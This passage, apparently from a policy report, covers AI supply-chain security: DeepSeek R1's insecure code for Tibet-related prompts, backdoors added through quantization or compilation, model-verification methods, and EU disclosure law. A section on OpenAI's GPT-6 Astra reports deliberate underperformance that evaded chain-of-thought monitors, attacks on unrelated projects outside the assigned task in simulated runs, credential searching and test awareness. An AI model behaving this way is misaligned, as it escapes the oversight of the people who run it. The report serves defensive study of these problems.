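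The weakness also appeared, often more strongly, in a smaller model that DeepSeek had made by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers. This is evidence against a backdoor hidden only in R1's weights, such as a cryptographic one, unless DeepSeek planted it in the smaller model too. It also means that a weakness can pass from one model to another through ordinary text, so a company that avoids R1 could still get the problem from a model built on Llama.

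If the weakness was accidental, DeepSeek could truthfully have told every customer that it had planted no backdoor, and it may not have known about the weakness until CrowdStrike published its findings. To find the problem itself, DeepSeek would have had to ask the model to write software for Falun Gong and check the security of the code, which a Chinese company has little reason to do. CrowdStrike points out that other suppliers' models could have similar weaknesses triggered by other words, without the suppliers knowing.

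People outside DeepSeek could also exploit the weakness. Anyone who reads CrowdStrike's study can guess which organisations are more likely to be running flawed code, although they would still have to find the flaws.

### Restrictions on DeepSeek

Governments acted before the cause was clear. On 24 July 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ordered federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove those they had. International Business Times UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department and the Navy had already banned DeepSeek from their devices, and that New York, Tennessee and Virginia had restricted its use by government staff.

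DHS did not publish its order until October. ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026) reports that agencies had 60 days from the July date to request exceptions, so the deadline passed about four weeks before the public notice. The Department of War and the Director of National Intelligence issued parallel orders, but Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026) notes that neither gave detailed reasons.

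DHS objected mainly that DeepSeek stores data in China and that Chinese law gives the government extensive access to it. It also warned that the models could produce biased or harmful content, according to MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products*. The data argument is strong against the online service but does not apply to an agency that runs the weights on an isolated machine. DHS added that the models themselves might contain malware or other vulnerabilities, but the research it cited was on DeepSeek's iPhone app, which is a separate program.

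The order nevertheless covers other companies' products developed using DeepSeek's technology. This goes further than the published evidence about the weights supports. It may still be sensible, because an agency doesn't need proof of a backdoor to prefer another supplier, and checking how every office had installed DeepSeek would be difficult.

In November two committees of the House of Representatives proposed going further by banning all Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, as Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compared these models to Huawei's equipment. Small American carriers kept buying that equipment after Congress warned against it, and Congress later spent $5 billion to replace it. The committees also argued that Chinese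 models may behave in ways that ordinary evaluations miss.

Uren called this part of the case "handwavy", because hidden problems are possible in any AI system and companies should guard against them wherever a model comes from. He is right that the precautions should be much the same. But suppliers differ in which government can give them secret orders, and a buyer can reasonably consider this even though it can't measure the risk by testing.

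Enforcing the rules is harder for software than for radio masts, because anyone can adapt a downloaded model and rename it. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built a coding model on top of a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. If a supplier did the same with a DeepSeek model, the order would cover the result. The Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026) explains that many federal contractors must now make reasonable inquiries about such products, including those their subcontractors supply, and report any they find within three business days.

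## Checking that the model in use is the model that was examined

A contractor who asks whether a product contains a renamed DeepSeek model usually has to take the supplier's word for it. A buyer who has examined a model has a similar problem, because the supplier may later run a different one.

Suppose a bank wants a language model to answer customers' questions about mortgages. It sends 100,000 examples of good answers to a supplier, which fine-tunes one of its own models on them and runs the result. The bank never receives the weights. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways to cheat such a client. The supplier could start from a cheaper model than the one the bank chose. It could charge for three passes over the 100,000 examples but make only one pass over half of them, which is a sixth of the work. A dishonest employee could add poisoned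 examples and delete them after training. Once the model is in service, the supplier could answer with the original model instead of the fine-tuned one, or send stored replies without running a model.

Someone also has to convert the trained model into a form that runs quickly, and could alter it while doing so. The bank therefore needs evidence about every step between its examples and the answers its customers receive.

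### Signed files and compressed copies

Model signing is the check that takes the least computing. The publisher computes a hash of each model file and signs the hashes with a private key. A buyer who recomputes the hashes and checks the signature knows that the holder of the key published exactly these files. An ordinary computer can hash a model of 14 billion parameters, about 28 gigabytes, in a minute or so. But the bank has no file to hash. Even if the supplier tells it the hash of the fine-tuned model, the bank can't see which file the server loaded.

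Even buyers who download a model often don't run the signed file. To save memory, they run a quantized copy, which stores each weight in about 4 bits instead of 16 and was usually made by a third party. That party could sign the copy too, but a dishonest one could also put a valid signature on a backdoored copy. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) therefore examines whether an outsider could repeat the quantization and get the same file bit for bit, much as the British inspectors tried to reproduce Huawei's software.

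One study looked at 198 of the most downloaded quantized models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. None came with a full record of how to rebuild it. The missing information was the build environment, such as the compiler and its settings, and the file format has no field for it. By comparison, the free operating system Debian can reproduce over 96% of its software packages.

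Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild eight files from four of the publishers' pages, and seven matched exactly on one type of processor once they had worked out two details that the pages left out. They also found a compiler setting that gave identical results on every machine they tested and made the model only 0.06% worse at predicting text. The publishers could easily fix much of this problem.

Without an exact match, an examiner has to judge whether the differences look like rounding. Liu and Tsai found that someone could alter up to about 0.2% of the weights at random, or 28 million weights in a model of 14 billion parameters, and stay within the normal variation. Their statistical test did not detect a more targeted edit.

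### Weaknesses added in export or compilation

Quantization changes the weights. Other conversion steps rewrite the sequence of calculations the model performs, and an attacker can add a hidden branch to that sequence that stays inactive until a trigger appears. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) surveys such attacks. The branch can survive complete retraining, because training adjusts the weights but not the structure. If a compiler adds the branch, a reviewer will not find it in the model's source code, just as nobody could find Thompson's backdoor in the source of the login command.

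Signing the weights does not prevent this attack, because the attacker does not need to change them. The supplier would have to sign the converted model as well, and an examiner would have to compare its structure with the original's or repeat the conversion with tools from another source. Automated scanners have flagged suspicious structures in public models, but according to Childress and colleagues, nobody had publicly shown that a trigger could activate those structures.

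### Bills of materials

A bill of materials lists the parts of a product. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), made up of the American agency CISA and its counterparts in the other six countries, published the minimum contents of such a list for an AI system. These supplement the minimum contents for software in general, which CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) updated in July.

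The AI guidance has seven groups of items. The bank's list would name the base model, the companies that trained and fine-tuned it, and its known weaknesses. It would include hashes of the model and the datasets, the sources of the data, and the names of those who labelled it. It would also cover the software and hardware that run the model and the security measures around it.

Such a list is most useful after something goes wrong. The law firm Foley gives the example of a factory whose AI inspection tool starts missing defects after an update. With a good list, the factory can find out whether the supplier changed the model, the data or a software library. The supplier has to update the list every time it changes one of these, which is probably the main burden.

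A bill of materials is weak proof. The author's signature shows who wrote the list and that nobody has altered it since, but the author may have been wrong or lying. Authors who don't have the model file may enter its hash as "unknown". Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) notes that the guidance is voluntary, unlike parallel duties under the EU's AI Act. The working group considers a list insufficient unless organisations connect it to tools such as vulnerability scanners. Foley adds that formats for AI lists are still immature, and that a supplier's own statements may not satisfy a court or regulator.

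### Testing the answers

The bank can also look for signs of substitution in the answers it receives. This is hard because language models generate words partly at random, and honest suppliers use different settings, such as the temperature, which controls how random the output is. *CertClaim* (2026) criticises several earlier tests for comparing a service with the claimed model under only one group of settings, so that an honest supplier that changes its settings appears to have substituted the model.

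*API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to allow for this. The auditor sends a service 200 prompts, uses its own copy of the claimed model to calculate how surprising each answer is, and then finds the temperature at which the answers are, on average, about as surprising as expected. This removes most differences that affect all the answers, such as those caused by an unusual setting, but an answer from a cheaper model may still stand out. The auditor counts the answers that are more than three standard deviations too surprising, and raises an alarm if there are more of them than an honest supplier's settings would produce.

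An audit costs less than $0.16 in service charges and takes two to eight minutes on a graphics chip. The company tried it on 26 apparently honest services, and the highest false-alarm rate was 6.9%. When another model answered 10% of the requests, the audit detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings. In one of the other three, the substitute was the previous version of the same model, and the audit never detected it. Even when that version answered 25% of the requests, the audit detected it only 7% of the time.

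The bank could not run this test on the supplier's private model, because the auditor needs the weights. Other tests need only a trusted sample of the model's behaviour, which the bank could collect when it first examines the model. *AgentProv* (2026) gives a model tasks that several tools could perform equally well and records which tool it picks. The test rejected all 630 pairs in which the model behind the service differed from the claimed one. *CertClaim* objects that a supplier could change these choices by rewriting the model's standing instructions.

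*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports a test for model substitution that is little affected by changes in sampling temperature. The test estimated that 4% of answers came from another model after a small temperature change, and 53% after a complete substitution. The second figure should have been 100%, so the test is better at detecting a substitution than at measuring its extent.

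All these tests look for a different model. A backdoored copy of the right model would normally pass.

### Checks that need the supplier's help

A supplier that cooperates can make its answers much easier to check. In *DiFR* (2025), the supplier and the examiner agree on the random seed, a number that fixes the model's random choices. An examiner who has the weights can then predict nearly every token (a word or piece of a word), and any mismatch needs an explanation. This adds no overhead for the supplier. The method could tell a 4-bit copy from the proper model almost perfectly after 300 tokens.

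*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) describes how to predict a model's answers down to the last bit on several types of NVIDIA chip. The examiner must know the hardware, the software versions, the weights and how the supplier divides the work between chips. The supplier also has to record how many requests it processed together at each step, which takes almost no effort.

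The supplier can also commit to the model's internal calculations as the model answers, by sending a fingerprint of them that it cannot later change. *TensorCommitments* (2026) reports that this slows recent models by less than 1%. An older method that checks only the last layers missed some attacks on earlier layers.

These methods usually require someone other than the supplier to run the model or part of it, and the supplier will not want to hand over its weights. Secure hardware can solve this. Some processors have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment or enclave, that even the machine's owner cannot read or interfere with. The chip signs a hash of the program in the enclave, and the bank checks the signature with the chip maker's public key. This attestation proves that a particular program ran on a genuine chip, so the bank relies on the chip maker instead of the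 supplier. *IMMACULATE* (2026) uses an enclave to run the claimed model at full precision and compares the results with those of the supplier's ordinary service.

Running everything in an enclave is slow. In tests by Jin and colleagues, a small image model took 211 seconds to train this way, compared with 7 seconds normally, and the larger models did not fit in the enclave's 16 gigabytes of memory. Some graphics chips now have enclaves too, which may reduce the slowdown, but support for them is inconsistent.

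Cryptographic proofs do not require trust in a chip maker. With a zero-knowledge proof, the supplier can show that it performed a calculation correctly without revealing the weights. Jin and colleagues report that the best current systems are thousands of times slower than running the model. One system added up to 15 minutes per token for a model with 13 billion parameters. At that rate, a 300-token reply about mortgages would take the bank's supplier about three days.

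### An auditable fine-tuning service

Jin and colleagues built their system, AFTUNE, as a compromise. The supplier trains on its ordinary machines and keeps records, and an enclave later repeats only the parts the bank chooses to check.

The supplier first publishes a hash of the base model. It then divides the training into blocks, each covering a few neighbouring layers for a few consecutive training steps. At the edges of each block it saves the weights, the values that pass from one layer to the next, and the corrections that training passes back. It sends hashes of all these records to the bank, so it can't change the records later without the bank being able to tell.

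After training, the bank picks some blocks. For each one, an enclave on the supplier's premises loads the saved values, checks them against the hashes, repeats the calculation and reports to the bank only whether the results agree, so the weights stay secret. The bank can rely on hashes that the supplier computed because each block has to start from the weights with which the previous one ended. The chain leads back to the published base model and to the bank's own examples, which the bank can hash itself.

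The cost depends on the size of the blocks. These figures are for fine-tuning Qwen3-14B, a model with 14 billion parameters, on 2,048 examples:

| Block size | Extra training time | Data stored | Time to check one block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, 4 steps | 28% | 304 GB | 30 seconds |
| 4 layers, 8 steps | 17% | 206 GB | 78 seconds |
| 4 layers, 16 steps | 11% | 179 GB | 122 seconds |

At the middle setting, three passes over the bank's 100,000 examples would produce about 30 terabytes of records, which the supplier could delete after the audit.

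Checking every block would take far longer than the training. Qwen3-14B has 40 layers, so the middle setting divides the test job into about 160 blocks. One enclave would need nearly three and a half hours to check them all, while the training took just over two minutes. Several enclaves can share the work, but a client would normally check only a sample.

If the supplier tampered with 16 of the 160 blocks and the bank checked 16 at random, the bank would have an 83% chance of catching it. If the supplier tampered with only two, the chance would be 19%, so a careful attacker would keep the change that small. Jin and colleagues tested two published attacks that each edit four layers. The edits affected just two blocks in this test, and both attacks were obvious when the client checked those blocks.

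The bank is more likely to catch a problem if it first decides which kind it fears most. To look for added training examples, it only needs to check the 16 blocks where data enters the model, which takes about 20 minutes. The supplier doesn't know in advance which blocks the bank will choose, and it could lose the bank as a customer if a single check fails.

AFTUNE can check answers in the same way. Keeping the records made Qwen3-14B 7–15% slower to respond, and checking one answer took 18–27 seconds. However, the usual 16-bit arithmetic produced rounding differences large enough to hide an attack, so Jin and colleagues conclude that the supplier must use 32-bit numbers when it answers. Their timings seem to come from 16-bit runs, in which case secure checking would be slower than these figures suggest.

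Jin and colleagues note that a client without such records cannot detect a planted backdoor while its trigger remains unknown. AFTUNE lets the bank detect tampering without knowing the trigger, but only if the tampering happens during fine-tuning. The system takes the published base model as its trusted starting point, so a backdoor already in that model would pass every check. A backdoor hidden in the bank's own examples would also pass. Jin and colleagues argue that the supplier cannot have prepared the base model against a particular client, since it published the hash before there was a contract, but it could still have prepared the model against banks in general.

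### Why nobody can simply repeat the training

Repeating the whole training and comparing hashes would be simpler for an auditor, but rounding differences between machines usually prevent this. A computer that keeps seven digits calculates 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 as 0 if it works from left to right, because rounding removes the 1 from the first sum. If it subtracts 100,000,000 from 100,000,000 first and then adds 1, it gets 1. Graphics chips add thousands of numbers in parallel, and the order can depend on the chip, the software and how the supplier divided the work.

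When a model only answers questions, an examiner can record these conditions and reproduce them, as the work on bit-exact answers shows. During training the differences accumulate, and Jin and colleagues found that errors grew as their enclave repeated longer stretches of training. Identical hardware and software help, but on some chips, some operations have no version that always gives the same result. AFTUNE has to save the weights more often around these operations, and it allows small numerical differences when it repeats a block.

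This weakens most claims about a model's provenance. Suppose a supplier publishes the hash of a dataset and says it trained the model only on that data. The hash identifies the dataset, but does not show that the supplier used it or that it used nothing else. Repeating the training would not settle the matter, so an auditor would have to rely on the supplier's records. Evidence like AFTUNE's is better, but the supplier has to collect it during training, so a buyer needs to ask for it before training starts.

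### Private training with a hidden exception

The bank's examples may contain customers' personal details, so it might choose a supplier that promises differential privacy. This is a mathematical guarantee that the trained model reveals very little about any one person in the data. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one person's record, let M be the training procedure, and let E be any set of possible results. The guarantee is:

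Pr(M(D) is in E) ≤ e^ε × Pr(M(D′) is in E) + δ

The numbers ε and δ are small. If ε is 0.1 and δ is practically zero, including someone's record can make any result at most about 10.5% more likely.

*Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (Bell, Thudi and colleagues, 2026) proves that no outside test can confirm this promise. In the proof, the supplier adds a signature backdoor to its training service, of the kind Goldwasser and colleagues described in 2022. A tester could find the backdoor only by forging a signature. If a certain part of the submitted dataset contains a valid signature, the service ignores the privacy rules and can even return the data.

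The same trick works on the finished model. Someone with the key could send it a question containing a signature and receive the bank's training data in reply. The bank would not discover this by auditing its own questions, because the supplier would answer those honestly.

Bell and colleagues propose an interactive proof in which the supplier commits to the data and then proves that it followed the privacy rules at the steps that matter, without showing the data to the examiner. Their training method needs fewer of these steps. For a simple classifier on the small task of recognising handwritten digits, the proof took 3 hours on a laptop, compared with about 100 hours for the previous approach. The method works only for problems with a convenient mathematical form, which excludes language models. It also covers only how the supplier trained the model, so the bank would need another check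 on what the supplier runs afterwards.

### Integrity and safety

An integrity check establishes that the model in use is the one that was examined, or that the supplier followed the agreed procedure. A model can pass every such check and still be dangerous. Liu and Tsai point to an attack in which someone prepares the original model so that honest quantization produces a harmful copy. An examiner who repeats the quantization gets an identical file, and all the signatures are valid.

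Juniper distributed the intruder's constant in official releases of its router software, so a customer could confirm that the software came from Juniper and still have the backdoor. Similarly, a bank whose copy of R1 matches DeepSeek's published hash has the real R1, including its tendency to write worse code for Tibetans.

Integrity checks keep a safety examination useful for longer. If a model passed Microsoft's scanner a year ago and the file now running has the same hash, the buyer can still rely on that result. If somebody has quantized or converted the model since the scan, the buyer should examine the new version.

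## What suppliers must disclose about weaknesses they know of

A buyer who re-examines a model after every change would save a lot of work if the supplier disclosed its own test results. Suppliers have mostly been free to keep those results to themselves. Since 11 September 2026, however, the European Union has required the makers of many digital products to report weaknesses that attackers are exploiting. From 11 December 2027, it will also require them to keep known weaknesses out of the products they sell.

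### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

Both rules come from the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), which covers software and hardware that connects to a device or network. The first of the *Annexes to the Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* contains the sales ban, which requires manufacturers to release products "without known exploitable vulnerabilities". A vulnerability is a weakness or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit. It counts as exploitable if an adversary could use it effectively under practical conditions, so a flaw that can be exploited only in a laboratory probably doesn't qualify.

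From December 2027, manufacturers will also have to assess each product's security risks, record the vulnerabilities they learn of, and deal with them for at least five years, unless people are likely to stop using the product sooner. A manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in someone else's component will have to tell whoever makes or maintains the component, and share any fix it has developed. If a product turns out not to meet the security requirements, the manufacturer will have to correct, withdraw or recall it.

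The ban would cover a backdoor planted by the supplier, since the supplier would know about it. But a supplier willing to plant a backdoor is unlikely to admit it, so the authorities would need some other way to find out. The Act will probably have more effect on suppliers that find a weakness in testing and would prefer not to spend money fixing it.

### Who hears about an exploited weakness

The reporting duty is narrower than the sales ban. Manufacturers must report a vulnerability when they learn of reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it in someone's system without the owner's permission. They must also report severe security incidents. A manufacturer that finds a weakness before any attacker has used it may report it but doesn't have to. The law firm Jones Day (2026) points out that the duty also covers products already on sale before December 2027.

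According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page on reporting, a company that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours. Within 72 hours of learning of the attacks, it must send a fuller notice describing the flaw in general terms and what users can do about it. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available. If neither ever does, which could easily happen with a weakness in a learned system, the final report is never due.

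The reports go to a national computer security incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The national team normally passes them on to its counterparts wherever the product is on sale, but it can delay this for security reasons, for instance while the manufacturer prepares a fix. In rare cases ENISA at first receives only a general description, for example because sharing more would harm the essential interests of the country concerned. A government could therefore know about an unrepaired flaw for a while when other governments do not. Such reports would be very useful to an intelligence chief like the one in Anderson's example, who had to choose between reporting a flaw and exploiting it.

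Manufacturers must also tell affected users, and where appropriate all users, but the European Union set no deadline in hours for this. If the manufacturer doesn't tell them in good time, the national team may tell them itself. A buyer who wants to hear within a day needs to put that in the contract.

Under the Act, sending a report does not by itself increase a company's liability. This gives companies one less reason to stay silent, although customers may still think less of a company that reports a problem.

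### Which AI systems the Act covers

Whether the Act covers an AI system depends more on how the buyer gets it than on what it does. The Act includes remote computing only if the product needs it to perform one of its functions and the manufacturer developed the software or is responsible for it. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the European Commission's July 2026 guidance excludes software that runs remotely and that the user merely accesses. The guidance is not binding, but the authorities are likely to follow it.

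| How the buyer gets the model | Does the Act cover it? |
|---|---|
| Inside a program that the buyer installs | Yes |
| Through an app whose maker also developed and runs the model | Yes, including the remote part that the app needs |
| Through an app that relies on another company's model | The app is covered, but probably not the other company's service |
| Through a direct connection to the supplier's computers | Generally not |
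| As free weights, downloaded from a website | Unclear |
| In a product made only for defence or national security | No |

The Act does not cover one of the most common arrangements, in which a company connects its own systems to a model running on the supplier's computers. A separate EU directive sets security duties for cloud providers, but those duties concern how the providers protect their networks.

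Free weights are harder to classify. The Act covers free software if the publisher supplies it commercially, which may include a company giving weights away to attract customers to its paid service. But the Act defines software as computer code, and a file of weights contains only numbers, so lawyers will presumably argue about whether it counts as software. Anyone who builds the weights into a program and sells it is a manufacturer and will have to take care that the weights do not make the program insecure.

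Some products fall under both the Cyber Resilience Act and the EU's AI Act, which sets stricter rules for "high-risk" uses such as deciding on loans. If such a product meets the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements and its maker formally declares this, it also legally counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements.

### Whether a jailbreak counts

Makers of conventional software can usually fix a known flaw before release. But every large developer of language models knows that some jailbreaks will work on its model, and nobody knows how to remove them all. If each such jailbreak counts as a known exploitable vulnerability, the Act bans every product that contains a language model.

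Some attacks fit the definition easily. When an adversary sends an email that makes an AI office assistant forward confidential files, the adversary has used a weakness in the product to steal data, as in an ordinary hacking attack. It makes little difference that the weakness is in the model's weights rather than in a line of code.

The case is harder when a user persuades a chatbot to explain something it should refuse. The Act mainly concerns a product's ability to protect data and functions, and here the user has stolen no data and the product still works. Refusing is arguably one of the chatbot's functions, but if the user runs it on their own computer, they own the system and have presumably given themselves permission, so there would be nothing to report.

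R1 writes insecure code for Tibetan groups, which is an even stranger case because an attacker would exploit the resulting website instead of the model. Now that CrowdStrike has published its study, any company that sells a product based on R1 would struggle to claim it didn't know about the flaw.

The European Union softened the ban by imposing it only "where applicable" and on the basis of the manufacturer's own risk assessment. A supplier could argue that it had trained the model to resist hijacking, added filters and monitoring, and reduced the remaining risk to an acceptable level. Regulators will probably accept some version of this argument, because a literal reading of the ban would prohibit the sale of products that millions of people already use.

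Under the more lenient reading, the supplier decides first which weaknesses matter. The authorities can demand to see its assessment, but buyers have no such right. The Act also does not define "known", so it is unclear whether a supplier knows of a vulnerability when it knows only that about one attack in a hundred will succeed, and not which one.

### The AI Act and the American scheme

The EU's AI Act covers some suppliers that the Cyber Resilience Act leaves out. Article 53 requires companies that offer general-purpose models, including models served online, to give documentation to companies that build those models into their own systems. The documentation must explain the model's capabilities and limitations well enough for the companies receiving it to meet their own obligations. Free and open-source models are exempt unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

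According to TechTarget's *How the AI Executive Order shifts vendor management strategies*, the duties began in August 2025, the European Commission could enforce them from August 2026, and older models have until August 2027 to comply.

This duty helps a software company that builds a mortgage adviser on somebody else's model, but the bank that buys the adviser has to rely on the software company to pass the information on. A supplier could also probably meet the duty with a general warning that people can jailbreak or hijack its model. The software company would learn very little from that warning about how often this happens.

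The United States has chosen a voluntary scheme. In Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), President Trump told agencies to develop a classified way of measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order rules out using the scheme to create a compulsory licence for new models.

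Customers get little from this directly. The order lets officials share their assessments with developers and researchers but does not mention customers. Because the threshold is classified, customers cannot check a supplier's claim that its model falls below it. The tests measure how well a model can attack other systems, which is a poor guide to how easily an outsider could turn the model against its own user.

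TechTarget nevertheless suggests that buyers ask whether a supplier takes part, because a company that can support a secure 30-day examination probably controls its releases well. In another article, TechTarget questions whether the scheme will really be voluntary for companies that want federal contracts. If they feel obliged to take part, the government will learn more about their models, but other buyers will not.

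The order also created a clearinghouse where government and industry coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes. The NSA helped set it up, which makes sense given the agency's expertise. But the clearinghouse will receive details of unrepaired flaws. The Dual EC affair is a good reason to prohibit exploiting them before a fix is ready, and the order contains no such rule.

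In the United States, Colorado will require developers of certain automated decision systems to tell organisations that use those systems about known limitations and important updates from January 2027. California requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework that includes ways to report critical safety incidents.

### What OpenAI published about GPT-6 Astra

Developers often publish much more about their models' faults than these laws require. They do so in system cards, which accompany new models and describe how the developer tested them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is a long and fairly candid example. OpenAI released it with the model on 3 September 2026, eight days before the EU's reporting duty began.

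Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at the "Critical" level of its own scale for hacking ability. With the right tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human guidance. The buyer has less reason to worry about this ability than other people do, but the card also contains a lot about how Astra might fail its own users.

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, measured how often hidden instructions could hijack Astra. When attackers had 15 attempts at each task, at least one succeeded in an estimated 8.5% of cases, compared with 27.0% for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's deliberately difficult simulations of office work, Astra had its usual instructions to ask before doing anything important. It still produced a harmful outcome the user had not intended 3.0% of the time, compared with 8.0% for Sol.

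The breakdown of that 3.0% is more useful to a buyer than the total. The instructions to ask first reduced unauthorised transactions from 6.8% to 4.3% but didn't reduce data leaks, which went from 4.3% to 4.5%. A company could reasonably conclude that the instructions offer some protection for its money but that it should keep confidential files away from the model. It shouldn't expect the same failure rates in its own offices, because OpenAI designed the tests to be difficult.

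OpenAI also reported that Astra had become harder to monitor. Models like Astra write working notes, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and developers use other models to check these notes for signs of misconduct. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test on purpose and avoid detection. The monitor that read its notes caught less than 11% of the questions Astra had deliberately got wrong, compared with nearly all for Sol. OpenAI concluded that if the model secretly tried to underperform, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

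The company had told Astra to cheat in these tests, so the results show what the model can do rather than what it tends to do. They still matter to a buyer who plans to rely on the notes for supervision. Customers also receive only summaries of the notes, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tested Astra before its release, found that up to 80% of the summaries were missing in some long simulated hacking tasks.

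### An outside test that found what OpenAI's did not

AISI's most worrying result was about whether Astra stays within its assigned task. OpenAI had built a test for this after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. The test gave models very hard hacking exercises with tempting but forbidden targets nearby. Sol seriously attacked those targets 55.4% of the time, and Astra never did.

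AISI used different exercises, in which the model appeared to have internet access and earlier attempts had failed. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked software projects unrelated to its task. Everything was simulated, so nobody was harmed. When AISI made it clearer that the internet was off limits, the number fell to 2 of 500.

A buyer can use this result immediately by writing explicit limits into the model's instructions. But the result does not show how Astra would behave on a real network. The model often considered that the setting might be a simulation, and AISI does not yet know how much this affected its behavior. A model that attacks only targets it correctly believes to be fake would be much less dangerous than the figures suggest.

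The card's account of this test has no figure for Sol, so a buyer cannot use it to tell whether the newer model is better or worse than the older one.

Someone in a hurry might read only OpenAI's one-page *Safety overview* (2026). To OpenAI's credit, it includes the decline in monitoring, but it describes Astra as better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope and omits AISI's result. It also reports that Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of OpenAI's own programming work. According to the full card, those flags fell from 73 to 34 in about 54,000 tasks. The card also says that Astra searched for passwords and other credentials more often than Sol did, which matters to a buyer whose network stores many passwords.

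### What OpenAI withheld

OpenAI withheld the names of some software in which it had found flaws. In one of its tests, 21 of the 22 hacking challenges involved a previously unknown flaw. In another, Astra discovered two unknown flaws by itself, and OpenAI said it was telling the software's maintainers. This is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the maintainer first and publishes the details later, usually once a fix exists. Users remain exposed in the meantime, but immediate publication would expose them more.

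These were flaws in other people's products. For Astra's own weaknesses, OpenAI gave success rates and a few edited examples of misbehaviour. It revealed very little about the training data except that it was diverse and that OpenAI had filtered it, partly to reduce personal information. A buyer therefore can't infer likely weaknesses from how the model was trained, as OpenAI can.

Independent tests compensate for this only partly. Apollo Research, another outside examiner, had three days with the model. In 41% of samples at one setting, it found that Astra mentioned being tested in its notes. Apollo did not consider the low rate of misbehaviour in its tests to be substantial evidence either way. AISI also reported that it had limited time and could not finish some of its tests.

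The card has also changed since its release. On 9 September OpenAI expanded its account of the tests' limitations and removed a chart comparing models, and on 22 September it corrected Astra's scores on medical questions. These corrections are welcome, but a buyer who relied on the original should have kept a copy and should check whether anything important to its decision has changed.

### Patching and retraining

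The case for disclosing a flaw in ordinary software depends heavily on the developer's ability to patch it. The developer finds the faulty lines, changes them, tests the result and sends it to customers. Patches sometimes cause new problems, as one of Huawei's did, but engineers can usually show that the original flaw is gone and that most of the program is unchanged.

A model has no faulty line of code to correct, but the developer can train it further on examples of the attack paired with the responses it wants. This adjusts many weights at once. The new model will probably resist the attacks it has seen and some similar ones, but nobody can list the attacks that still work. The training may also have changed unrelated behaviour.

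OpenAI trained Astra against automated attackers, then tested it against others held out of training. Astra resisted these well too, so it had learned more than a list of forbidden prompts. But it had also become harder to monitor, and OpenAI was still investigating why. A customer that switched from Sol to Astra for better protection against hijacking also got a model whose working notes revealed less.

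A filter outside the model is quicker to install and can block a known attack within hours without changing the weights. It would probably count as a mitigating measure under the Cyber Resilience Act. But attackers can often reword the prompt to get past it, and a broad filter also blocks legitimate requests. The developer can't add a filter to weights that people have already downloaded, although it can publish one and hope they use it.

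### The argument over disclosure

People who favour disclosure argue that buyers cannot protect themselves from a weakness they have never heard of. If a company knows that strangers can hijack its email assistant, it can require approval before the assistant sends anything. Disclosure also pressures the supplier to fix the problem. Opponents reply that attackers read the same announcements, and that an announcement does more harm if there is no patch.

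A simple model shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose that without disclosure, attackers harm 2% of a supplier's customers each year through a certain weakness. Disclosure multiplies the risk to unprotected customers by k, but a share x of customers protect themselves completely. The proportion harmed is then 2% × k × (1 − x), which is below 2% only if:

x > 1 − 1/k

If disclosure triples the risk to unprotected customers, it reduces the total harm only if more than two thirds of them protect themselves. If there is a good patch, perhaps 90% would do so, and disclosure would help even if it made the risk almost ten times as high. If there is no patch and only 20% can manage without the risky feature, disclosure helps only if the risk rises by less than a quarter.

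Nobody knows k for most weaknesses, but the factors that affect it are clear. If a jailbreak is already circulating online, k is close to 1 and silence protects only the supplier. If a specialist team took several months to find the weakness, k could be very large. If a backdoor works only with a secret key, announcing that it exists barely helps outsiders without the key, but it lets customers stop using the model. Disclosure is therefore easiest to justify for exclusive weaknesses like this one, which suppliers also have the most reason to hide.

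A supplier can also raise x without raising k very much by choosing what to reveal. Customers need to know how often attempts to hijack an agent succeed, in what kind of work, and which precautions reduce the risk, but they seldom need the prompt used. OpenAI's card gives much of this information without revealing the attacks. Selective disclosure fails when the warning gives away the attack. Tibetan organisations could protect themselves from R1's insecure code only if somebody told them that mentioning Tibet was the problem, but that warning also showed attackers where to look.

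Disclosure also puts a supplier at a disadvantage if its competitors don't do the same. Buyers who cannot judge quality may see its long list of faults and choose a competitor that disclosed none, as in the market for lemons. This is probably the best argument for making disclosure compulsory, since every supplier would then have to publish comparable figures.

### Official advice and contract terms

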